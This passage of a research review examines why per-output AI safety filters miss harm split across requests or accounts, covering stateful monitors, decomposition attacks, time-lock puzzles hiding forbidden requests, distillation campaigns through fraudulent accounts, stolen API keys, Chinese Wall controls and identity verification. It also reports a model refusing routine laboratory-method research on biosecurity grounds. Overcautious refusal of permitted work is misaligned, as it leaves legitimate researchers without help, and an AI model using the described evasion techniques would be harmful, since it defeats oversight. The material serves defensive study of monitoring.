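The two tests measured different things. Pramod and colleagues counted a task as caught if any message in a long conversation raised a flag, and they accepted a false alarm in one out of ten honest conversations. Their monitor also read the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. In one of their examples, the agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords long before it reaches the final goal. That email is harmful on its own, so a filter that flags it has caught an ordinary harmful output.

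Pramod and colleagues add that good results on their test don't show how well a monitor handles people who deliberately try to evade it. Careless people are easier to catch because their requests reveal their purpose. A filter can recognise a request for "an email that will get my landlord to type in his password" from that message alone, because honest people don't ask for that.

A task also can't be split indefinitely. A chatbot has to be allowed to print single letters, and any text can be built from them, but a person who asks for the right letters in the right order must already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that their attack needs a user who knows how the pieces fit together.

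A filter that blocks the larger pieces should therefore force attackers to supply more of the knowledge themselves, but this may help less than it seems to. When Brown and colleagues split their questions into more pieces, the weak model that combined the answers got more of the questions right. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and the pieces of a long practical project might be harder to combine.

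### What a monitor of a single run can enforce

Fred Schneider, who later helped to develop the theory of hyperproperties, proved a limit on a broader class of safeguards. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program run step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and many of the protections in operating systems work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only under these conditions:

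- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

The rule "Never send a message after reading a file" meets both conditions. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" doesn't, because any wait might end in the next second, but "Nobody waits more than a minute" meets both.

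A rule against leaking secrets fails the first condition because, as with the hospital's booking page, only comparing runs can reveal the leak. No monitor of this kind can therefore enforce that rule exactly.

A filter that sees one output can enforce a stricter rule instead. The hospital could stop the page from showing any appointment, which would prevent the leak but also block many harmless bookings. Schneider points out that a stronger rule may forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, every run. The museum faces the same choice when it considers refusing every question about lorries.

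Schneider's monitors are more powerful than per-output classifiers because they can remember everything so far in the run. The implications of his theorem for combined harm therefore depend on what counts as a run. If each payroll total is a separate run, as it is for a filter that starts afresh with each output, no monitor can enforce exactly the rule "never publish two totals that differ by one person." If a run includes everything the firm ever publishes, a monitor can enforce that rule by blocking the April total.

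The monitor must also be able to stop the step that completes the harm. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends the theory to cases where a monitor can see some actions but can't prevent them. With redacted documents, for example, an agency may see another agency release a second copy of a report but be unable to stop it. To rule out the combination, it would have to withhold its own copy in advance, without knowing whether the other would ever appear.

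### Pieces that few honest people want

An attacker may need some outputs that few honest people want. Suppose a thief needs three answers from the museum's chatbot. For every thief who asks, 50,000 visitors want the opening hours, 2,000 drivers want the rules for lorries, and four locksmiths want to know which lock is on the side door. Withholding any one answer ruins the plan, so the museum should withhold the one about the lock. The chatbot then refuses four honest people for each thief, instead of thousands.

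Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turned this into a theorem. Let d be the number of honest requests for the rarest necessary piece, for each request by an attacker. Let B be the number of honest refusals that the company will accept. If the company can't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate it can achieve is

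1 − B/d,

or zero once B reaches d. If the museum accepts two refusals for each thief, it can refuse the lock question half the time, and the thief will succeed half the time. The formula assumes that the attacker tries only once and has no other way to get the missing piece. A thief who can simply ask again gains a lot from a filter that refuses only half the time.

Sun and colleagues also calculated what share of harmless requests a defender would have to refuse to stop 91 harmful programming tasks. They used 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code and assumed the defender knew exactly which piece each request would supply. This defender would have to refuse 17.5% of the harmless requests to stop every task, or 2.2% to stop the quarter of the tasks that required the fewest refusals.

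These percentages apply only to requests for the same pieces, so the share of all traffic would be much smaller. But the researchers left out any task that included a piece with fewer than ten harmless requests, and they used language models to write those requests. The test therefore can't show how often a real harmful project depends on something that hardly anyone else wants.

Somebody also has to identify the rare piece. A filter that blocks the lock question looks at only one output, but it works because a person considered the whole theft beforehand and put locks on a list. Officials who apply the keystone principle to state secrets have the same task. Blocking the piece can protect against plans that someone has anticipated, as long as the attacker can't get it elsewhere.

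### Blocking a whole subject

Even if every piece is common, a company can refuse everything on the subject. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), describe a case where this would block too many legitimate requests. A phishing email is an ordinary message that asks the reader to open a link or an attachment. The danger is in what the reader opens, which isn't shown to the language model. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing every phishing email.

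For other subjects, refusing legitimate requests along with harmful ones is acceptable. A model can't tell whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so many developers refuse all such requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to their essay, objects to blanket statements that rule out safeguards in the model itself. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because the original essay allows for exceptions.

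Biology is a harder case because the worst outcome is catastrophic and many people have legitimate reasons to ask. For a while, Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's first biology filter would block legitimate requests. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes the effect on ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four models that anyone can download. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from the downloadable models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

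This result comes from a single question, and it doesn't mean that downloadable models would be as good at dangerous work. But an attacker can switch models as easily as an honest researcher can. Blocking a subject therefore denies attackers only the help that the blocked model gives better than the alternatives, while honest users lose everything the filter refuses.

### Giving the filter more to look at

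The developer decides how much the filter sees. When Pramod and colleagues gave their monitor the whole conversation instead of one message, it caught 96% of the split tasks, up from 78%, with the same limit on false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that judging an account afterwards is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. By then, the account may have made hundreds of queries, and an attack that has already happened can be evidence of what they were for.

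A safeguard with this much context no longer evaluates each output in isolation, so its success doesn't refute the argument. It also has limits, especially if an attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

Even a lot of context may not reveal someone's purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found about 35 research efforts that might support biological weapons in 30 days of activity. McPhillips (2026) writes in the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. The users in the five cases it described were working scientists, although they had got around regional restrictions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Anthropic's investigators could study whole projects and still weren't sure, so a filter that reads only one answer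 is unlikely to judge intent correctly.

### Harm that is too hard to recognise

Filters can also miss harm that is contained in a single request or output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some of this harm is too hard for any efficient filter to recognise, although a filter with enough computing time could detect it.

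The main theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message that anyone can read after a long calculation. In one version, the reader has to work out

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring the number r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. The person who made the puzzle chose n by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up.

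An attacker could, in theory, put a forbidden request inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as ordinary text. A large model with enough computing time could solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter that has to run much faster than the model couldn't distinguish the disguised text from innocent text. Ball and colleagues also proved that there can be models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

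These theorems show that such models are possible, but not that existing models behave this way. They also depend on the unproved assumption that nobody can find a faster way to solve the puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs are contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them.

A filter checking a time-lock puzzle has all the information it needs but too little time, while a filter checking the payroll would lack the March total however long it had, so the two problems need different remedies. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model itself, because an outside filter may be unable to work out what a text means. But even a model with excellent judgment would give the driver and the thief the same answer if it saw only their questions. Access to every earlier output,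 in turn, would not give a filter enough time to solve the puzzle.

*LLM Censorship* also uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, to prove that no method can determine for every possible program whether it does something forbidden. This result is easy to confuse with the argument about combined harm, but it too concerns a single text. Strictly, it applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, although checking what a real program does is also very hard in practice.

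### How much a filter can do in each case

The premises hold to different degrees in different fields, so a per-output filter is more useful in some than in others:

| Outputs | What a per-output filter can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Suppress figures that cover very few people or that one large firm dominates | Notice that two large groups differ by one person |
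| Versions of a trained model | Block an answer that repeats someone's private record | Tell what the answer reveals to someone who kept the old version |
| Redacted copies | Find text left underneath a black box, and treat identical passages alike | Know which passages another copy shows |
| Security patches | Check that the new version is safe to run | Hide what changed, or block the patch without leaving machines exposed |
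| Split tasks | Block a rare but necessary piece or a whole subject, and catch people who reveal their purpose | Separate an attacker's request for a common piece from an honest one |

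## Monitors that remember earlier requests

A *stateful monitor* checks a request together with earlier ones, from one user or from many. Suppose one visitor asks a museum's chatbot about lorry access on Monday, the lock on the side door on Tuesday and the guards' shifts on Wednesday. A filter that checked each question alone might pass all three, but someone reading them together would suspect a planned burglary. A stateful monitor's ability to catch a harmful task depends mainly on whether it has access to all the pieces.

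### Reading an exchange, then a conversation

The smallest step beyond judging an output alone is to read the answer together with the request, as Anthropic's newer weapons filters do. The filter checks the request first, then repeatedly checks the request and the partial answer together as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues asked outside testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of separate filters and two in 226,000 attempts against the combined filter, about half the rate.

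Reading more text takes more computation, and the combined filter needed 50% more computing power than the pair. Anthropic's finished system first checks all traffic with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses numbers the language model already computes as it works. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This system needed about a fortieth of the combined filter's computing power, and testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. A monitor with a longer memory needs a similar division of labour, because rereading a user's whole history with a large model at every request would take far too much computing power.

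A monitor can also read a whole conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for chatbots, image generators and agents. Each task has a version split into innocent-looking steps, and these versions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The researchers added a small language model as a monitor, which judged all the steps so far after each new one. With a carefully written prompt, it stopped 93% of the attacks and cut costs by 90% and delay by half. The researchers called this kind of defence "surprisingly easy", and the monitor held up under deliberate attempts to defeat it.

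A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues later ran one of the same monitoring prompts on a different model, using the collection's agent tasks. The monitor caught 94% of the split tasks at a setting that flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Both results suggest that a split task is fairly easy to recognise when the monitor sees every step in one conversation.

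A monitor can now also follow a conversation without slowing the main model much. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps a running summary as it reads. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of agent activity, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. With the probe on its own chip, the main model produced text 0.6% more slowly.

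### When to raise the alarm

A monitor's timing matters as well as its catch rate, because an alarm is of little use after an agent has sent off stolen data. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to measure timing. For each harmful task, they marked a window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the final goal. They then tested 17 monitor configurations.

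With the same 10% limit on false alarms, most monitors caught at least 78% of the split tasks, but the first flag fell inside the window for only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early, and many were for preparatory steps that were harmless on their own. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found one raised before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

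If a monitor flags a malicious user during the preparatory steps, it has no basis for letting an honest user continue after the same steps. A monitor that scores well on a benchmark by flagging preparation could therefore do worse on a service where many honest projects begin the same way.

The monitors also often flagged refusals. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most of the models tested. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A company might still want to know who made the request, but interrupting the conversation would add little protection.

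Memory designed to catch one threat may not help with another. In a *prompt injection* attack, the user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email. A monitor that read the whole conversation for signs of a harmful plan scored 0.96 out of 1 on split tasks but only 0.52 on injections, barely better than chance. When instructed to judge the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. All these results come from simulated conversations, in which a single language model wrote the agents' messages and made up their tools' replies.

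### Grouping requests from many accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time misses a task whose steps are in several. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's investigators had to connect the pieces themselves. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such connections while requests are still arriving:

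1. An ordinary monitor reads the new request and its conversation, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average for each existing group of earlier requests, whoever sent them. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
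4. Each group keeps a record of its suspicious requests. The system calls for a review if the group's highest scores add up to more than a set total, or if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself.
5. A language model reads the new request next to the most suspicious earlier ones in the group, then allows or refuses it.

Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and a group of requests needs review when its five highest scores total more than 1.5. Five questions about the museum arrive from five accounts, each scoring 0.35. None is close to being refused, but their scores total 1.75, so the language model reads all five together.

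Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises of the kind used in security competitions, each divided among agents that saw only their own part. They hid 50 of these exercises among harmless conversations with coding and web-browsing agents. An exercise counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

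| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Tasks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same catch rate of 85%, the monitor with memory refused half as many honest conversations as the ordinary monitor, and it caught tasks about 30% earlier. But the ordinary monitor caught more than half of the tasks without any memory, so many of the pieces must have shown some sign of their purpose. Both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic around the attacks, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of memory narrows as that traffic grows very large. A commercial service probably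 has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six people with full access to the monitor also spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that ambiguous requests stayed in the groups for too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers changed the design. The researchers were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who try to break a safeguard tend to send variations of the same message, even from different accounts, and the monitor puts those variations in the same group.

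### What a 2% error rate means for millions of users

Suppose a service has five million honest users who each have one conversation a day. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in 100,000 conversations every day. If the errors were random, 45% of users would experience at least one in a month. If people spent five minutes checking each flag, the company would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

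Harm is rare, so nearly every flag would be wrong. If 50 of the day's conversations belonged to harmful projects and the monitor flagged all 50, about one flag in 2,000 would be correct. At their refusal rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's weapons filters would refuse about 2,500 conversations a day on the same service.

A monitor with a 2% error rate can still be useful for selecting what to check more carefully. If the second check upheld only one in 100 of the false alarms, 1,000 a day would remain. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will uphold many more. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers, which helps to explain why they work well as a pair.

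### Identical records, different worlds

Suppose three accounts send the museum's chatbot one question each, about lorries, the side door and the opening hours. The accounts might belong to a driver, a locksmith and a tourist who have never met, or they might all belong to a thief who combines the answers at home and uses them to burgle the museum. If the museum cannot link the accounts, its records are the same in both cases, down to the wording and time of each question. Any monitor that works from those records must therefore treat the questions the same way in both cases.

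Sun and colleagues proved this for monitors with unlimited computing power, a complete history of requests and perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplies. Calculating something new from the records, such as a draft answer, a suspicion score or the model's internal activity, doesn't help, because the result would be identical in the two worlds. The only fact the monitor lacks is who will read the answers together, which happens outside the service.

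The monitor can still refuse some requests without knowing who sent them. Sun and colleagues' formula for a single task, 1 − B/d, extends to a whole list of tasks. B is still the number of honest refusals the company will accept, and D is the number of honest requests for each task's rarest necessary piece, added up over all the tasks. If each attacker tries only once, the lowest success rate the company can guarantee for every task on the list is

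max{0, 1 − B/D}.

The monitor can achieve exactly this by tossing a weighted coin once at the start and, if it lands heads, refusing the rarest piece of every task from then on. Stopping every task for certain means refusing D honest requests.

In the study's simplest case, 91 harmful programming tasks are made up of 365 pieces, and one honest user asks for each piece. D is then 91. Stopping every task means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%. A company willing to refuse only 10% of them would have to let attackers succeed 60% of the time, and at 1% attackers would succeed 96% of the time. The same formula gives 17.5% for the study's larger set of honest requests, which is lower because some pieces in that set are rarer than others and the monitor can refuse those.

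If one honest request in 1,000 asked for a piece on the list, refusing a quarter of those requests would mean refusing 0.025% of all honest requests, a smaller share than Anthropic's weapons filters block. That might be acceptable for a short list of catastrophic tasks, but the share would grow as the company added tasks.

The monitor can do much better if it can recognise honest users, for example when they request the same piece repeatedly through accounts the service knows, while the attacker's request comes from an unfamiliar account. In the study's most favourable case of this kind, the monitor could stop every task by refusing about 0.8% of the matching requests. A persistent attacker is harder to stop, because each new request is another chance to obtain a piece, and the company learns nothing from its refusals about who the attacker is.

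Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors, including versions of the two systems described above. The monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1% of matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The original cumulative monitor stopped 93% of attacks within single conversations, but the version tested here let through 97.6% of the main set of tasks when the pieces came from unconnected accounts. This was the best result among the monitors that stayed within the limits. The version of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped none of the tasks.

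These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Brown and colleagues asked their monitor to separate hacking exercises from ordinary coding and browsing, so the harmful pieces could resemble one another more than they resembled the harmless traffic. Sun and colleagues surrounded each harmful piece with honest requests for exactly the same thing. They may also have underestimated some of the monitors, because four of the language models used as judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the honest requests the actual question came later. Better judges might have done somewhat better, though none could outperform the formula.

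### How careful are real misusers?

The theorem describes an attacker whose accounts have nothing in common that the company can detect. There seem to be no published figures on how many real misusers are that careful. Companies can report only the campaigns they notice, so their reports probably overrepresent careless attackers.

The best-documented examples are campaigns to copy language models. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies normally use this technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it without permission by asking a model a huge number of ordinary questions. An honest customer might want any one of the answers, but millions of them together can transfer much of the model's skill. If this counts as harm, it is harm by assembly on a very large scale. Anthropic argues that it does count,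 partly because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

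In Anthropic's example of a typical request, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which nobody would block on its own. The company became suspicious because variations of such requests arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Other evidence then connected the accounts. Those it attributes to DeepSeek had matching traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic says it has since built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but unlike academic researchers, it hasn't published the tools' error rates.

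*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) summarises two newer campaigns from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The largest involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic linked because they all used one fixed prompt. In the other, an intermediary forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, each of which sent only about six requests a day.

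The first campaign was careless enough for even a simple monitor to find. The second looked much more like ordinary use, but Anthropic still found it. This is some evidence that accounts are rarely as unconnected as the theorem assumes, even when each one looks normal.

### Finding a group by its questions alone

Khilar tested how well a company could detect coordinated accounts from the text of their questions alone, if payment details and other technical clues all failed. The test mixed real chatbot conversations from WildChat with questions from 50 simulated accounts that were working together to copy a model's skill at mathematics. Each account asked no more questions in a week than a typical user.

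Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Khilar's monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way. On 17 weeks of data set aside for a final test, its main versions detected the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of harmless weeks. That is about one false alarm a year, a much smaller burden than wrongly refusing 2% of conversations, although each alarm flags a whole group of accounts.

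This method is limited because ordinary users also act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send near-identical requests from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of five, and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks. Khilar proved that the monitor can then detect the campaign at most 5% of the time, which is 1% divided by one-fifth. In a simulation, an honest team running a standard mathematics test on the model from a few accounts set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copying campaign did.

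The monitor's success also depended on the campaign's share of the accounts being compared, which was 14% to 50% in the successful tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns. On a large commercial service, 50 accounts would be far less than 2.5% of the total.

The method looks more promising as a supplement to other clues. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found nearly all the rest, though Khilar specified how many there were and set the threshold under ideal conditions. Simulated campaigns that escaped every monitor were also less effective, giving the copying model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. That result comes from one very small model and one mathematics test, and it doesn't apply to an intermediary with real customers, whose questions are naturally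 varied.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the data collected by copying campaigns had fallen by around 90% to 99%. Monitoring was only part of the reason. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer, which is especially valuable for training a copy. The estimate also leaves out any campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The system's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that it blocks.

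### The cost in privacy

A per-output classifier can discard each request as soon as it has judged it, but a monitor that compares requests over time has to store them. Nearly everything it stores comes from people who have done nothing wrong, many of whom tell chatbots about illnesses, debts or disputes at work. Keeping requests for longer can help catch slower campaigns, but it also makes more of this material available to a thief, a court or a curious employee.

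Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Joining records across accounts extends that surveillance. The company may connect accounts that a person keeps separate for work and private life, and it may review an innocent user's conversation because it resembles a stranger's. At a false positive rate of 2%, the service with five million users would expose up to 100,000 innocent conversations a day to a second reader, either a person or another model.

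The monitor's decisions can also leak information. Khilar warns that pooling all users' questions can open "side channels", which are indirect ways for one user to learn about others. In a system like Brown and colleagues', whether the chatbot answers a borderline question can depend on what other people have asked. If it answered a question about the museum's side door last week but refuses the same question today, the user might guess that someone else has been asking about the building. The refusal is itself an output, as it was when the salary database refused to give a maximum.

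A company could reduce some of these risks by keeping only totals and adding noise to them. A count of how many accounts used a particular prompt would still reveal a campaign with 3,500 accounts, even if the count was off by three. The same noise would hide a task split among three accounts, because differential privacy is meant to conceal the influence of a few people. Noisy totals are therefore much better for finding large copying campaigns than for finding one careful attacker. The company would still have to look at individual accounts before closing any.

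Detecting a task split between models from different companies would reduce privacy further, because no single company has all the pieces, however much its monitors remember. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Indicators such as a suspicious network address reveal fairly little about honest users. To recognise a task from its ordinary-looking pieces, the companies would have to compare what people had asked, and most of those people would have no connection to the task.

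## Limiting who can combine outputs and what they gain

An organisation can disrupt a harmful combination without knowing what anyone is planning. It can stop one person from collecting outputs that are dangerous together, or remove knowledge from a model so that its combined answers are less useful.

### Keeping the pieces apart

Financial firms often advise companies that compete with one another. An analyst who has read one oil company's confidential plans could misuse them when advising its rival, but either company's files would be safe with an analyst who had never seen the other's. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models the industry's usual safeguard mathematically.

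In the *Chinese Wall* model, every file belongs to a company, and companies that compete belong to the same *conflict class*. A new analyst can open any file. If she opens one of Oil Company-A's files first, she can no longer open Oil Company-B's, but she can still open Bank-A's because banks are in a different class. Which oil company's files she can't open depends on which company she chose first.

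Write x for a file's conflict class and y for its company. The computer lets a user open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

A person can open a new file only if each file they opened earlier is in a different class or belongs to the same company. The computer needs a list of conflicts and a record of who has opened what, but it doesn't need to examine the files for signs of harm.

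The museum could treat its answers about lorries, the side-door lock and the guards' shifts as the files of three competing companies. Each visitor could then learn only one of the three answers. The driver and the locksmith would still get the answers they needed, but a removal firm that needed both the lorry and lock answers would get only one.

Walls also require extra staff. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, and may need more to cover its other clients. Brewer and Nash point out that if all five choose to work on Oil Company-A, none of them can open Oil Company-B's files.

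Information can also get round a wall indirectly. One analyst might copy something from Oil Company-A's files into Bank-A's, where a colleague who works for Oil Company-B could read it. So the model restricts where people can write as well as what they can read. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) found the writing rule very restrictive because it let each user write to only one file, and only early on. His version adds new walls as information moves.

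The model fails if the computer can't identify the user. Brewer and Nash warn against applying the rule separately to each program a person runs, because anyone could then open two competitors' files by using two programs. A second chatbot account would defeat the museum's wall in the same way.

It also fails if people collude, because the computer tracks only what each person has opened on it, and two analysts can still exchange secrets in person. Financial firms can discourage this by threatening dismissal or prosecution, and in the UK the stock exchange's rules on these walls had the force of law. A chatbot company has few such penalties to use against an anonymous user.

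Finally, somebody has to know in advance which pieces conflict. The model lets analysts compare competitors using disguised data, and Brewer and Nash assume that nobody can work out which company the data came from. A wall can therefore stop identifiable people within one organisation from combining or comparing pieces that are known to conflict. It can't protect published statistics, redacted documents or security patches, because anyone can obtain both pieces.

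### Checking who is asking

AI companies have begun to verify people's identities before giving them access to sensitive abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work because the same skills help defenders and attackers. Verified professionals can apply for weaker restrictions at one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

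| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

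Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they take precautions such as background checks and provide evidence of their work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

OpenAI began a similar scheme for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* called the scheme "an identity and trust-based framework". The company's current programme, Daybreak, has a Blue level for individuals and organisations and a Red level for organisations only.

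Access for biology research is narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission, and they must report any misuse or suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use a separate OpenAI biology model since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

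In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and promised to give verified biologists more access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents a later model, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, that only vetted organisations can use.

These programmes don't directly prevent decomposition, because an attacker can send the harmless-looking requests from an ordinary account. Verification helps when at least one necessary piece is available only to verified users. Suppose that for every thief who asks the museum about its side-door lock, four locksmiths ask too. If three of the locksmiths verify their identities, the museum can refuse everyone who hasn't and turn away one honest person for each thief instead of four. This works only if the thief can't pass the check.

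Knowing who its customers are also lets a company connect one person's requests over time. Without that connection, even a perfect monitor can't tell a thief from several unrelated visitors. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data. A security firm needs Anthropic's separate approval to use the programme for clients, and may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. These rules make each customer responsible for its own users, but they can't stop employees of two customers from privately sharing answers.

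A company can also make new accounts more expensive. At $10 each, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese developers would have cost $240,000, but a thief who split a plan among three accounts would have paid $30. Fees therefore work better against large copying campaigns than against a small number of well-chosen questions. But a developer running a large campaign might still consider $240,000 a reasonable price for a copy of a leading model's skills, and a fee high enough to deter that developer would exclude many students.

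### Exclusion, privacy and stolen accounts

Verification can exclude people who have a good reason to ask but little proof of it. An independent security researcher can't apply for the upper levels at either company. At OpenAI, this also limits what they can do with recent models, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard restrictions for Blue members. Under Anthropic's rules, a small testing firm without industry credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm can't meet that standard, however skilled its staff, but a state-backed group might be able to set up a front company that does.

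The checks also create new collections of sensitive data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, an outside firm, Persona, turns a user's selfie into a face template and compares it with the identity document. Anthropic promises in *Identity verification* that it uses this data only to confirm who people are. Users may still object. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after complaints.

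ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that a US government watchdog has warned about identity data being concentrated in a few vendors. Identity records can also contribute to harm when combined with other data. A leaked list of names might show only who uses a chatbot, and a leaked set of anonymous conversations might not identify anyone. But if both leaked with matching account numbers, someone who had both could learn which person had asked about an illness or a debt.

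An attacker can avoid the checks by stealing access from someone who has passed them. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API keys, the codes that let software use an account. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked only at the account would have seen a legitimate customer.

Both companies have tightened their rules on account security. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to sign in with a credential stored on a physical device. Organisations in Anthropic's programme must replace API keys at least every seven days. This would have reduced the criminals' three weeks to one, unless they could also steal the replacements. From 15 December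 2026, Anthropic will also ban long-lived keys at the lowest level of access.

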